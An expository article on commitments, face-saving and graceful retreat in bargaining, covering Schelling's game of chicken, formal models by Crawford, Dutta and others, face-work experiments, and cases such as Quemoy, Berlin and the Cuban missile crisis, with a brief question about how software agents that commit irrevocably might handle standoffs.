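# Face-saving, apology and graceful retreat from commitments, among people and among artificial agents

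## Commitments, face and the problem of backing down

In the study of bargaining and diplomacy, a commitment is a step that prevents an agent from departing from an announced course of action, or penalizes it for doing so. Unions, house buyers and governments all commit themselves to make an opponent concede. Sometimes the opponent does not concede, and carrying on would be ruinous. Most people then try to back down while keeping some of their credibility. They reinterpret what they said, give a reason, apologize, or accept someone else's proposal. Social scientists have written about such face-saving since at least the 1950s, mostly among people and states. The same problem now arises for software agents, which may be able to bind themselves more tightly than any person can.

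The island of Quemoy, close to the Chinese mainland, shows how a commitment can be useful but hard to leave. Chiang Kai-shek's Chinese Nationalists still held it after losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Schelling (1966) describes how Chiang moved many of his best troops there. Evacuating under fire would have been extremely difficult, so the troops would have had to fight if the Communists attacked, and the United States, which had undertaken to defend Formosa (Taiwan), would probably have had to help them. By giving up his own option to leave, Chiang also bound his ally. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. Schelling thought almost everyone in America would have been relieved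 if an earthquake had sunk the island, because leaving it would then not have been a retreat.

### The game of chicken

Quemoy was a standoff, in which two parties held incompatible positions and both stood to lose heavily if neither yielded. Game theorists study such situations through the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a slower version in which two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

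| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The sizes of the payoffs are only illustrative, but their order makes the game chicken. The worst result for both parties is in the bottom right-hand cell, the breakdown, where neither yields.

Each driver should stand firm if the other will yield, and yield if the other will stand firm. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B yields. Standing firm gives A an average payoff of p − 10(1 − p), and yielding gives −(1 − p), so standing firm is better only when p is above 0.9. B can do the same calculation, and both know that each would rather back up than explode, but the payoffs don't determine which of them gives way.

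A can change that by making its own position worse. Suppose A arranges to lose a further amount, c, whenever it yields. A now loses 1 + c if it yields to a firm B, and once c is larger than 9, A does better to stand firm whatever B does. If B can see this, it must choose between −1 for yielding and −10 for standing firm, so it yields, and A wins without losing c. The amount c is the cost of backing down, which is what an agent loses by departing from its commitment, apart from what it concedes.

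In *Thomas C. Schelling*, a memoir of his mentor, the political scientist Jervis (2016) says the tactic works because of this added penalty for backing down. He recalls that earlier writers on bargaining had noticed people taking public positions that made retreat harder, but had attributed this to error or emotion. The table also shows that the tactic fails if B has also arranged a c of more than 9, because both then stand firm and each gets −10.

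Schelling illustrates the same logic with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. He can't prove this just by saying it, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he only needs to show the seller the bet. However, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A contract like this is therefore binding only to the extent that the person who can cancel it is hard to reach or persuade.

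The logic of bargaining this way is more certain than how often people and governments do it. Jervis finds examples easy to find but knows of no systematic research on how common they are, and he notes that decision-makers naturally like to keep their options open. Some later cases may have occurred because officials had read Schelling.

### Demands, threats and promises

A commitment is credible to the extent that the other party expects its maker to keep it. Demands, threats and promises all need credibility, but they bind in different ways.

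A demand, such as the buyer's $16,000, fixes its maker's own position and leaves the other party to take it or leave it. A threat fixes a reaction to something the other party may do. Schelling reserves "threat" for acts that the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway; if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A promise is a commitment to the party who benefits from it, and people need promises wherever an agreement leaves one side with a reason to cheat. Most threats include an implicit promise. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if he believes he will be safe when he stops.

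Someone who has received a promise can release its maker, but the target of a threat usually cannot, even if he wants to. The threatener has often staked his reputation with that same target, who cannot convincingly promise to forget that a threat was empty. Once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out no longer serves its original purpose, and both parties have an interest in undoing it. Schelling observes that they may still fail to do so together, because different ways of undoing it lead to different settlements. Dropping a demand is also awkward because, besides moving its maker toward the opponent's terms, it leads the opponent to expect him to be less firm next time.

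### Face

One thing a person or state can lose by visibly backing down is face, the standing they claim before others. In *Interaction Ritual*, a collection that includes his 1955 essay "On Face-Work", the sociologist Goffman (1967) starts from the fact that people who deal with one another inevitably take what he calls a line, a pattern of words and acts that conveys their view of the situation and of everyone in it, especially themselves. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by that line. Other people base their responses on the line, so the person is in a sense stuck with it, even if nobody intended a commitment. If he changes it radically, the others will have prepared for actions that no longer fit, and the encounter falls into confusion.

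Goffman also argues that people cooperate to protect one another's face. A rule of self-respect requires each person to live up to the face he has claimed, and a rule of considerateness requires him to go to some lengths to save the face of others present. The two rules produce a working acceptance, in which participants let each other's lines stand whether or not they privately agree. Street sellers exploit this by taking a line that will be discredited unless the customer buys, and a reluctant customer may buy to spare the seller embarrassment.

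Goffman relied on observation and anecdote, not measurement, and he saw limits to the cooperation. He noted that people show more consideration for the feelings of the powerful, and that they can more freely accept humiliation in front of strangers they will never meet again. He wrote about social encounters, and others applied his idea to crises between governments. Jervis built his first book on international signaling from the work of Schelling and Goffman. Schelling had already quoted Goffman's remark that etiquette warns men against asking for a New Year's Eve date too early, because that makes it hard for the woman to find a gentle excuse.

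Between hostile states, face includes an adversary's belief that a state will keep its commitments. According to *The Art of Commitment*, if the United States had left Berlin or Formosa under duress, the loss of face that mattered most would have been the loss of Soviet belief that it would do elsewhere what it insisted it would do there. An adversary has no duty to protect that belief. From 1958 on, the Chinese Communists kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy to make any withdrawal look forced, and Schelling suspected that they enjoyed the result.

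People may leave an opponent a way to retreat out of self-interest rather than considerateness. When Xenophon had to charge a hill, he left the enemy on it a way to run, and the Roman writer Vegetius commended the maxim that one should make a golden bridge for a fleeing enemy. How easily a government can back down without losing face also depends on what its opponent has demanded. A government that refrains from an attack never has to admit that a threat stopped it, but this is harder to hide when it undoes something it has already done. After October 1962, the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

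### Schelling's dilemma

Anyone making a commitment may have reason to keep a quiet way out, but the opponent can look for it too. *The Art of Commitment* argues that commitments that a declaration could undo "would be worthless in the first place". Dulles, for example, could not have escaped the commitment to Quemoy in 1958 by announcing that nobody cared about it. Governments attach honor and reputation to a position so that they cannot leave it at short notice, and when they do leave, they discredit their other commitments.

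Berlin illustrates both halves of the argument. The western sector was clearly defined and had some 7,000 American troops in it. They could not have beaten the Soviet army, but their deaths would have guaranteed that the fighting would not stop there, and the Soviets did not cross the line. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western governments were able to interpret their obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling thought that the Soviets had probably counted on this. That is conjecture about Soviet motives, though the incentive he describes is clear. Even so, American officials had to argue afterwards that their essential rights were intact, and they did not fully persuade people.

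Yet a party that cannot back out of a commitment cannot correct a mistake. It may have committed itself to a demand that the other party would not accept. It may also have a commitment it never deliberately chose, as the United States did at Quemoy. In the table's terms, if B turns out to be unable to yield, A would be 9 better off yielding, except that A has already attached a penalty of more than 9 to doing so. That penalty made the commitment believable to B, and it now keeps A from backing down.

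### A society in which words bind absolutely

Most actual commitments fall between these extremes. To isolate the pure case, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the phrase "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer and seller of a house know each other's limits, bargaining becomes a race to say the phrase first. The buyer gets the house for $16,000 by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". Whoever speaks second can only accept or walk away, and accepts. If the phrase binds only some people in the society, they have the advantage, because their offers are final while everyone else is known to be merely bargaining.

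Schelling then adds a delay. The two must bargain by letter, and the phrase binds when the writer signs, although the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller's letter, signed at $19,000, is already in the post. Neither can take the commitment back, so there is no sale, even though both would have preferred a price in between to no sale. Neither was irrational or misjudged the other's limits, but each committed without knowing what the other had done.

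Awareness of this danger holds people back to some degree. With the payoffs in the table, and if two unsigned letters lead to a compromise worth 0 to each side, signing without knowing whether the other side has signed is worthwhile only if the chance that it has not is above nine in ten. But the danger does not restrain both sides equally when one is known to be out of reach of the post. That party has an advantage because news of the other's commitment cannot reach and deter him, so the other must avoid the collision alone.

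Schelling thought it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most of the available methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available, which leaves room for retreat. A party can retreat in four main ways. It can reinterpret its commitment so that its actions seem consistent with it, which Schelling called casuistry. It can justify the departure with a reason its audience may accept, such as new information. It can apologize, admitting the breach and trying to repair the damage. Or it can accept a third party's proposal, and so appear to concede to a mediator instead of to its opponent.

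Artificial agents could bring the imagined society closer to reality. A program can make a commitment that states its conditions and actions precisely, that others can check, and that takes effect automatically. Two such programs might race to commit first, as the buyer and the seller do, and each might commit before learning that the other has. Would such agents lack the four retreats that people use? Would that make their standoffs more dangerous, and what could their designers provide instead?

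## How the cost of backing down shapes a standoff

Schelling's tactic works when one party arranges a penalty for yielding and the other sees it in time. But people often announce a demand before they know the penalty for dropping it. A union leader who promises her members a 5% raise may learn only later whether they would forgive her for accepting 3% or vote her out. Excuses, apologies and the other retreats make forgiveness more likely. This should make standoffs safer in one respect, since a party with an easy way out seldom has to hold on until it is ruined. But an easy way out also lowers the risk of making a demand, and it gives the opponent a reason to doubt that demand and make one of its own. Economists have built several models to work out how these effects combine.

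### Why rational parties can fail to agree

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's informal account into a formal game. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, restates it in a slightly simpler form. With 100 units to divide, it runs as follows:

1. Each party announces a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over.
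2. If they add up to more than 100, each party learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other's. The cost is either zero or so high that no concession is worth it. Both parties knew from the start that each had a chance q of facing the high cost.
3. Each party decides, again without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold to its demand or accept what the other has left it.
4. If one holds and the other accepts, the first gets its full demand. If both accept, each gets what the other left it plus half of the remainder. If both hold, they get nothing.

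A party with a high cost of backing down always holds to its demand. When the demands are incompatible, the parties therefore fail to agree if both have that high cost, which happens with probability q².

Even if both parties understand all this, they may not settle on asking for 50 each, because one can gain by asking for more. Suppose q is one in four, and A asks for 60 while B asks for 50. There is a 9/16 chance that both are free to back down, in which case both do and A gets 55. There is a 3/16 chance that only A is stuck, so B yields and A gets 60, and the same chance that only B is stuck, so A accepts 50. In the remaining 1/16 of cases, both are stuck and A gets nothing. A's average is 51.6, which is more than the certain 50 from asking for 50, while B's average falls to 42.2.

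Dutta proves that when q is below one half, meaning that backing down will probably be free, every equilibrium in this model carries some risk of breakdown, although the two parties are also less likely to be stuck at the same time. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither party can improve on by changing only its own.) Crawford found that equilibria without breakdown typically exist when high costs are likely. At q = 0.6, for example, A would have to ask for more than 106 units, when only 100 are available, for the possible gain to make up for the risk.

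For every q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which each party demands 50(1 + q). At q = 0.5, both ask for 75. A party that turns out to be free expects 37.5 whether it holds or yields, and in this equilibrium it yields, so breakdown happens only when neither party is free, which is a quarter of cases. Asking for more would backfire, because the opponent would be left with so little that it would hold even when free. Breakdown can happen without either party making a mistake, since each demand is a worthwhile gamble given what the other is doing.

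Crawford's result depends on the assumption of all-or-nothing costs. He started with costs that could take any value in a range, but found that version too hard to solve. Dutta returns to it and assumes that, after making their demands, both parties observe both costs with a very small error. If the parties face the same cost, no equilibrium then involves breakdown. If their costs are independent, breakdown also disappears, provided that high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. Intermediate costs make the difference because they add a risk to greedy demands, since an opponent who would bear a moderate cost to accept 40 may refuse to bear it to accept 20. With all-or-nothing costs and the same public information, breakdown persists, and both parties demanding everything is an equilibrium. Crawford's model therefore shows that negotiations between rational parties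 can break down, but how often they would do so depends on how the parties' costs are distributed.

### Commitments that might fail

In Crawford's model, a party that can back down without penalty still chooses whether to do so. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2008) model, chance decides. Each party can try to commit before talks begin, and the attempt either forces it to hold its position or forces it to back down, with fixed probabilities. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, list the conditions under which such parties may be unable to avoid incompatible commitments: the commitments are irreversible, the parties can attempt them only before negotiating, attempts cost little, and they may fail. Dutta adds that in this model both parties make the highest possible demand.

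Dutta also objects to the assumption because it is easy to think of something that would prevent a person from backing down, but hard to think of something that would make her back down whatever her opponent did. If both parties are free to choose and one is about to yield, the other should want to hold firm. The objection applies well to a single negotiator who controls her own decisions, but less well to a leader whose cabinet might overrule him.

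Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* suggests that an attempt to commit may fail because the party finds an excuse to break its word without harming its reputation, or a valid legal reason to escape a contract. On this reading, q partly measures how scarce face-saving retreats are.

Tatur's example is Greece's negotiation with its creditors in 2015. On May 15 Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras assured the Greek people that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labor issues. On July 13 he signed a preliminary agreement that accepted pension cuts and a more liberal labor market, among other terms, in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Most observers had not expected the government to keep to its "red lines", but Tatur argues that there was still a reason to announce them, because even a weak commitment can shift the compromise. In his model each party's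 attempt to commit itself has only a small probability of success. The parties make slightly incompatible demands and almost always settle in between, but the party whose attempts succeed more often gets more.

### An illustration with 100 units

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens as commitments become harder to escape. Two parties again divide 100 units. Each either stays flexible or tries to commit to a demand of 80. Each attempt holds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one attempt holds, the party that made it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If no attempt holds, they get 50 each. If both hold, the talks break down and each gets 0.

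If A tries and B stays flexible, A expects 50 + 30q and B expects 50 − 30q. If both try, breakdown has probability q². Otherwise they share the full 100, so each expects 50(1 − q²). Trying is always worthwhile against a flexible opponent. Against an opponent who also tries, it is worthwhile when 50(1 − q²) is more than 50 − 30q, that is, when q is below 0.6.

Both parties therefore try to commit when q is below 0.6. When q is 0.6 or higher, the example becomes a game of chicken, in which each party wants to commit only if the other will not. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tries with probability 0.6/q, which makes the other indifferent between trying and staying flexible. Each party's commitment then holds with an overall probability of 0.6, so the chance of breakdown is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, for any q in this range.

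| Chance that an attempt holds (q) | Chance that each party tries | Chance of breakdown | Each party expects | If the other tries: stay flexible | If the other tries: try too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1% | 49.5 | 47 | 49.5 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 9% | 45.5 | 41 | 45.5 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 37.5 | 35 | 37.5 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 36% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 36% | 32 | 26 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 36% | 32 | 20 | 0 |

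Easier retreat makes breakdown less likely, but only over part of the range. When q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of breakdown drops from 36% to 9%, and each party's expected payoff rises from 32 to 45.5. When q falls from 1 to 0.6, the chance of breakdown doesn't change, because the parties make up for the weaker commitments by attempting them more often.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose A tries to commit first, and B sees the attempt but doesn't yet know whether it will hold. If q is 1, B can only choose between 20 and 0, so it yields, A gets 80, and there is no breakdown. If q is 0.5, B expects 35 from staying flexible and 37.5 from trying to commit as well, so it tries, and a quarter of such standoffs end in breakdown. A commitment that might fail can therefore give the opponent a reason to commit too. When moves are visible and their order is fixed, breakdown is most likely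 if q is just below 0.6, because at higher values B stays flexible and at lower values both commitments are less likely to hold.

The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs. Both parties try even when success is very unlikely because the example attaches no penalty to failed attempts. If each attempt lowered a party's payoff by 3 units, neither would try at any q below 0.1, because the expected gain even against a flexible opponent, 30q, would be less than 3. The example also fixes each party's demand at 80. In Crawford's model they would ask for only 55 each at q = 0.1, because weak commitments support only modest demands.

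### Public demands as a prisoner's dilemma

When q is below 0.6, the parties in the illustration face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither tried. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) found a prisoner's dilemma in the public demands that negotiators make before talks. Backing down from such a demand hurts a negotiator politically at home, and political scientists call part of that harm an audience cost.

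In the model in Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), negotiators with incompatible demands keep exchanging offers instead of making a single choice between holding firm and yielding. A negotiator who accepts less than she demanded incurs a cost proportional to the difference.

Another invented example shows how this can trap both sides. Two governments divide 100 units, and each can either demand 60 in public or make no public demand. A government that accepts less than its public demand loses half a unit for every unit it concedes. They settle on the division that maximizes the product of their net gains, a standard prediction for such negotiations known as the Nash bargaining solution. If neither makes a public demand, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40, because settling for less has become painful for the government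 that made the demand. If both do, they divide the total equally, but each loses 5 for falling short of 60 and keeps 45, which is less than if neither had made a demand. Yet each government does better by making the demand whatever the other does, since it gets 60 instead of 50 if the other makes no demand and 45 instead of 40 if the other makes one.

No standoff in this example ends in breakdown. The loss consists of political penalties that both governments suffer for an agreement they could have reached without them, and both would gain from a rule that kept their opening positions private. The size of the loss also depends on the details of the bargaining. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, according to Dutta, the waste disappears only in the limit where delay does the negotiators no harm. In an earlier model by Muthoo (1996), where negotiators can make any demand, the equilibrium involves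 no waste.

### How a modest demand leaves the opponent room

In Dutta's model, as in Crawford's, the parties make a final choice between holding and yielding. The cost of yielding rises with the size of the concession, and both parties know the costs in advance. Dutta's examples are a union leader who may lose his job for accepting less than he demanded, and a president whose re-election becomes harder if she does the same.

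In the simplest version, each party loses an extra k units for every unit it concedes. Suppose k is 1 for both, B demands 50 out of 100, and both get nothing if neither yields. If A demands 60, the demands exceed the total by 10, so whoever yields must concede 10 units. B would keep 40 − 10 = 30 by yielding, and A would keep 50 − 10 = 40, so either would rather yield than get nothing. If A demands 90, the excess is 40 units. Yielding would leave B with 10 − 40 = −30, so B holds. A would still keep 50 − 40 = 10 by yielding, so A backs down and ends up with 10, when it could have had 50 by demanding 50.

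A's excessive demand in effect committed B. B's modest demand weakened A's commitment, because it left A enough to cover the penalty for retreating and still come out ahead. This gives a numerical reason for the old advice to build a golden bridge for a fleeing enemy. In this model, a party's power to commit depends partly on what its opponent demands, so a party can weaken the other's commitment by asking for less.

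In equilibrium, the two parties' demands add up to 100, and the ratio of B's share to A's lies between k(B)/(1 + k(A)) and (1 + k(B))/k(A), where k(A) and k(B) are the parties' penalties per unit of backing down. If both penalties are 1, each party gets between 33 and 67. If both are 4, the range narrows to between 44 and 56, because high penalties make it easy for each party to resist a greedy opponent. If A's penalty is 2 and B's is 1, A gets between 50 and 75. A higher penalty for backing down therefore helps a party when the total is divided, which gives it a reason to refuse a face-saving way out before bargaining begins, even if it would welcome one later.

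Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends this to negotiations with no fixed end. If both parties stick to their demands, they make new ones in the next round, and each loses something by waiting. If the parties would always abandon a plan when another would suit both of them better, they agree at once. Other equilibria involve delay, and in some the parties start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

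High costs of backing down don't cause breakdown in Dutta's model, but Crawford's parties risk it even when high costs are unlikely. The main difference is what the parties know. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), surveying this literature in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, write that when the parties know the costs and choose for themselves whether to back down, commitment typically affects only how much each party gets. In these models, the danger in a standoff usually comes from neither party knowing, when it makes its demand, whether it or its opponent will be able to retreat.

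### Commitments that expire

A commitment can also expire on its own. Miettinen and Perea (2015) study negotiators who take turns proposing a division and can commit before each round to a minimum share. These commitments lapse if the round fails, as when delegates return home after a failed meeting and get new instructions. Commitments this short never delay agreement. The first proposer gains nothing by committing, because it can either offer the share the other party has committed to or wait for the next round. The other party commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait. If a unit loses 10% of its value after each round, the shares approach 47% for the first proposer and 53% for the other party as the number of possible rounds grows and the cost of committing becomes negligible. Without commitments, the first proposer would have the advantage.

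The result changes when commitments expire at unpredictable times. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen model negotiators who start with incompatible commitments and wait for one commitment to decay. The wait is a war of attrition, in which both sides lose from the delay and each hopes the other's commitment will decay first. The faster the commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms. Easier retreat again changes who gets what, but incompatible demands now delay the agreement instead of preventing it.

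### What people do with binding commitments

In experiments, people don't always commit as aggressively as these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version only the responder could announce an irrevocable minimum before bargaining, and in another both could do so simultaneously. A purely self-interested responder should commit to 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than without an agreement. Responders instead committed to about half the total or a little more, and when both people could commit, they stayed even closer to half.

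In the later rounds, almost all pairs that could make commitments reached agreement, while pairs that couldn't still failed fairly often. Irrevocable commitments therefore did little harm, apparently because both people aimed for the same division. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the behavior. But an even split is an obvious way to divide 12 euros, and two governments with incompatible claims to an island may have no equally obvious solution.

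In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the minimum credible, as Schelling would have predicted. However, the responders' commitments didn't depend on whether they would know what the proposer had committed to, so the risk of incompatible commitments doesn't seem to have restrained them. Many also chose penalties too low to bind them fully.

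*The Face of Bargaining* reports a two-person experiment in which the ability to make threats made agreement harder. Pairs had the most difficulty agreeing when both people could threaten, and somewhat less when only one could. They earned as much as possible only when neither could. The paper discusses the results partly in terms of the players' need to maintain face.

### Paying to protect face

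The models represent the cost of backing down as a number but don't explain where it comes from. Experiments by the psychologist B. R. Brown suggest that face is one source, and that people will give up money to save it. In a 1968 experiment described in Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, a programmed opponent systematically exploited the participants. An audience then told some of them that they looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been similarly exploited, that they looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and did so more severely, even though this meant sacrificing some of their own earnings. According to Druckman's *Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*, people in Brown's wider series of experiments also gave up money to avoid looking foolish in front of an audience that was judging them.

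The opponent had treated both groups alike, so the difference probably came from what the audience told them. But Brown's participants were restoring lost face and had no commitment of their own to back out of. Johnson's own experiment is closer to a standoff, because his participants had already started toward a goal when someone threatened them.

Johnson tested 20 male undergraduates in Buffalo, New York. Each played a nation moving across a map toward one of three goals, and only the first nation to reach a goal won its points. The opponent, who was secretly working for Johnson, always headed for the most valuable goal, Goal Z, worth 3,000 points. After the participant's first move toward Goal Z, the opponent sent him a note that ended, "If you go to Goal Z I will fine you 3,000 points." A participant who believed this had good reason to turn back, because the fine would cancel the whole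 prize and he could still head for another goal worth 1,000 points.

To vary the need to save face, Johnson changed who plotted the moves on a large wall map. For half of the participants it was a man, and for the other half a woman whom Johnson described as attractive. Johnson assumed that the men would care more about how they looked to her.

| Participant's response to the threat | Low need to save face | High need to save face |
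|---|---|---|
| Complied at once | 9 | 2 |
| Refused at first, then complied | 1 | 4 |
| Never complied | 0 | 4 |

The difference is large for such a small experiment, but the 20 participants were all male students at one university, and the woman's presence may have affected them in ways unrelated to face. Johnson also dropped two other participants who had not moved toward the most valuable goal at the start. Even so, the questionnaire answers fit his explanation. Participants in the high-face group thought it less important to avoid the fine and were less inclined to think that greed motivated their opponent. Johnson concluded that they saw the threat as a personal attack instead of a move in an economic competition.

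He concluded that people should deliver threats in private. Announcing a threat openly may make it more credible, but it also puts the target under public pressure, so it can make backing down harder for both sides.

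## Reinterpreting the commitment so that no retreat is visible

The participants in Johnson's experiment had to retreat on a large wall map, where everyone in the room could see a piece turn away from Goal Z. Negotiators and governments usually find it easier to hide a retreat. If a demand is loosely worded, or few people see the final terms, a party can concede and still claim to have kept its word.

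### Casuistry

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) calls this kind of reinterpretation casuistry, meaning ingenious argument about how a rule applies to a particular case. A party that concedes gives ground and also looks less firm. The opponent may conclude that the original commitment was a fraud and doubt the next one as well. A party that has to concede therefore needs an "excuse", and Schelling thought the best kind was a new reading of the old commitment that makes the concession consistent with it. The reading has to persuade the opponent, because its purpose is to protect the opponent's opinion of the party's firmness.

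A union leader who promised her members a 5% raise without giving a basis for the number has little room to retreat. But suppose she promised that wages would keep up with productivity, and calculated 5% from that. If the employer measures productivity over a different period and gets 3%, she can accept 3% and say that she defended the principle. She probably had a principle from the start, because a bare number is hard to defend. Schelling asks why a union that insists on $2.07½ an hour could not take $2.02¼. Tying the number to profit sharing or the cost of living makes the demand firmer, but it also lets someone recalculate the number.

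In this example the employer supplies the new reading, which Schelling found the more interesting use of casuistry. A party can argue that its opponent isn't really committed, or has misjudged what the commitment requires. It can also confuse the terms until the opponent's own supporters can't tell whether he has kept his word. Such arguments weaken an opponent who wants to hold firm, but they help one who has already decided to make a moderate concession, so the party that stands to gain from the concession has good reason to offer them. It must then avoid treating the concession as a victory. Schelling advises denying oneself "too great a reward" from the concession, because otherwise the opponent won't make it.

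The game of chicken shows why this is worth doing. B loses 10 in a breakdown and 1 + c by yielding to a firm opponent, where c is the penalty B suffers for backing down. If c is 12, B would lose 13 by yielding, so it stands firm. If A can offer a reading of the commitment that reduces c to 5, B loses only 6 by yielding, so it yields. A still gets what it was bargaining for and gives up only the chance to treat B as weak in later disputes.

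A government can also do this before any standoff begins. *The Art of Commitment* criticizes Western governments for treating the whole Communist bloc as if it were Soviet home territory. If the West implied that Hungary was no different from Moscow, the Soviets would find it harder to ignore an intrusion into Hungary. Schelling wanted Western governments to treat China and North Vietnam as remote from the Soviet Union, which would leave Soviet leaders freer to stay out of a conflict there.

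### Vague terms and settlements that nobody can compare

Sometimes a government leaves itself room to reinterpret a commitment when it first makes it. President Eisenhower and Secretary Dulles announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether the attack was part of an assault on Formosa or a prelude to one. The American government would have to interpret the attackers' intentions, so it could have fought or stayed out and called either choice consistent with what it had said. The wording also gave the Communists a reason to keep any attack on Quemoy visibly limited.

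Much of the vagueness in commitments is unintended. Schelling points out that even carefully drafted statutes and contracts contain areas of doubt, because nobody can define a commitment in exact detail. He also notes that even people who jealously guard their rights overlook minor breaches when going to court would cost too much.

Parties can also settle on terms that nobody can easily compare with the original demand. Schelling's example is a wage demand that ends in fringe benefits with no clear wage equivalent. Suppose a union demands $2 an hour and the employer offers $1.60. If they agree on $1.80, everyone can see that each gave up 20 cents, but if the union accepts $1.60 with a better pension and longer holidays, its members can't easily tell whether they got more or less than they asked for.

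Schelling presents widening the agenda mainly as an employer's defense against a union that has staked its reputation on a number. The union's tactic works only if outsiders can see both the opening demand and the outcome. Adding other issues makes the two hard to compare, so it is harder for the union to claim that settling would damage its reputation. Widening the agenda also helps a union that already wants to settle. But the parties need something else to trade. Schelling observes that when two cars meet on a narrow road, the drivers have no custom of paying each other for the right of way.

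### A narrower account of the promise

After the Berlin Wall went up, the United States made statements about Western rights that Schelling saw as an effort to dismantle whatever commitment it previously had in East Berlin. By then, many people had expected the West to act, and some were disappointed. He thought the American government could have reduced the embarrassment through diplomatic preparation if it had foreseen the Wall and planned not to oppose it. It would also have had less to explain if it had never made claims about East Berlin that seemed inconsistent with the Wall.

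The Soviet government faced a similar problem over Cuba in 1962. In September it had warned, in a long, argumentative statement, that an attack on the island would be "the beginning of the unleashing of war". The statement also conceded that only a madman could expect such a war to hurt just the country under attack. On October 22, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviets remove their missiles. He presented the crisis as a dispute with the Soviet Union and expressed concern for the Cubans.

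The Soviet reply the next day accused the United States of piracy on the high seas and of dictating policy to Cuba, but did not directly address the demand to remove the missiles. It again promised a powerful blow if "the aggressors" started a war, but implied that the blockade was only piracy. On that reading, nothing had yet obliged the Soviets to fight. Schelling concluded that the Soviets chose this wording to dismantle an incomplete commitment rather than strengthen it. He inferred this from the published statements, without any record of what Soviet leaders intended.

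The Soviet reading had two advantages over the American one in Berlin. The Soviets offered it before anyone had attacked Cuba, so they were not yet explaining a failure to act, whereas the American statements about Berlin had to explain away something that had already happened. The Soviet reading also fit the words of the September warning, which concerned an attack. A distraction can also help, as in 1956, when the Suez crisis partly drew attention away from the West's failure to intervene in Hungary. The West's obligation there was slight, but Schelling thought that even this failure did the West some harm.

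### The secret understanding on the Jupiter missiles

The Soviet reading of the blockade did not settle what would happen to the missiles. On October 26, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter implying that Cuba would no longer need Soviet nuclear protection if the United States promised not to invade. Khrushchev could then withdraw the missiles and say that they had served their purpose. In a second letter, which arrived the next morning, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

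According to accounts collected by the National Security Archive, Kennedy formally accepted the terms implied in Khrushchev's first letter. He then sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to assure the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey, as the second letter demanded. An open trade would have looked to the American public and NATO allies like a concession to blackmail.

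In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy told him the president's greatest difficulty over Turkey was public discussion of the issue. He explained that NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there, and that unilaterally announcing their withdrawal would damage the alliance. He said the withdrawal would take at least four to five months, and that the president could say nothing about it in public.

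Khrushchev then set out the understanding in a letter, and on October 30 Robert Kennedy asked Ambassador Dobrynin to take it back. Dobrynin (1962) reports in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Kennedy feared the letter might surface one day and irreparably harm his political career. Kennedy could offer only his word as a guarantee, but he pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought refusing would only weaken the assurances he had received.

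The Soviets thus gave up written proof of the bargain. They could still have embarrassed President Kennedy by revealing it, but they risked losing the concession if they did so before the missiles left Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that Robert Kennedy had instructions to say that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it.

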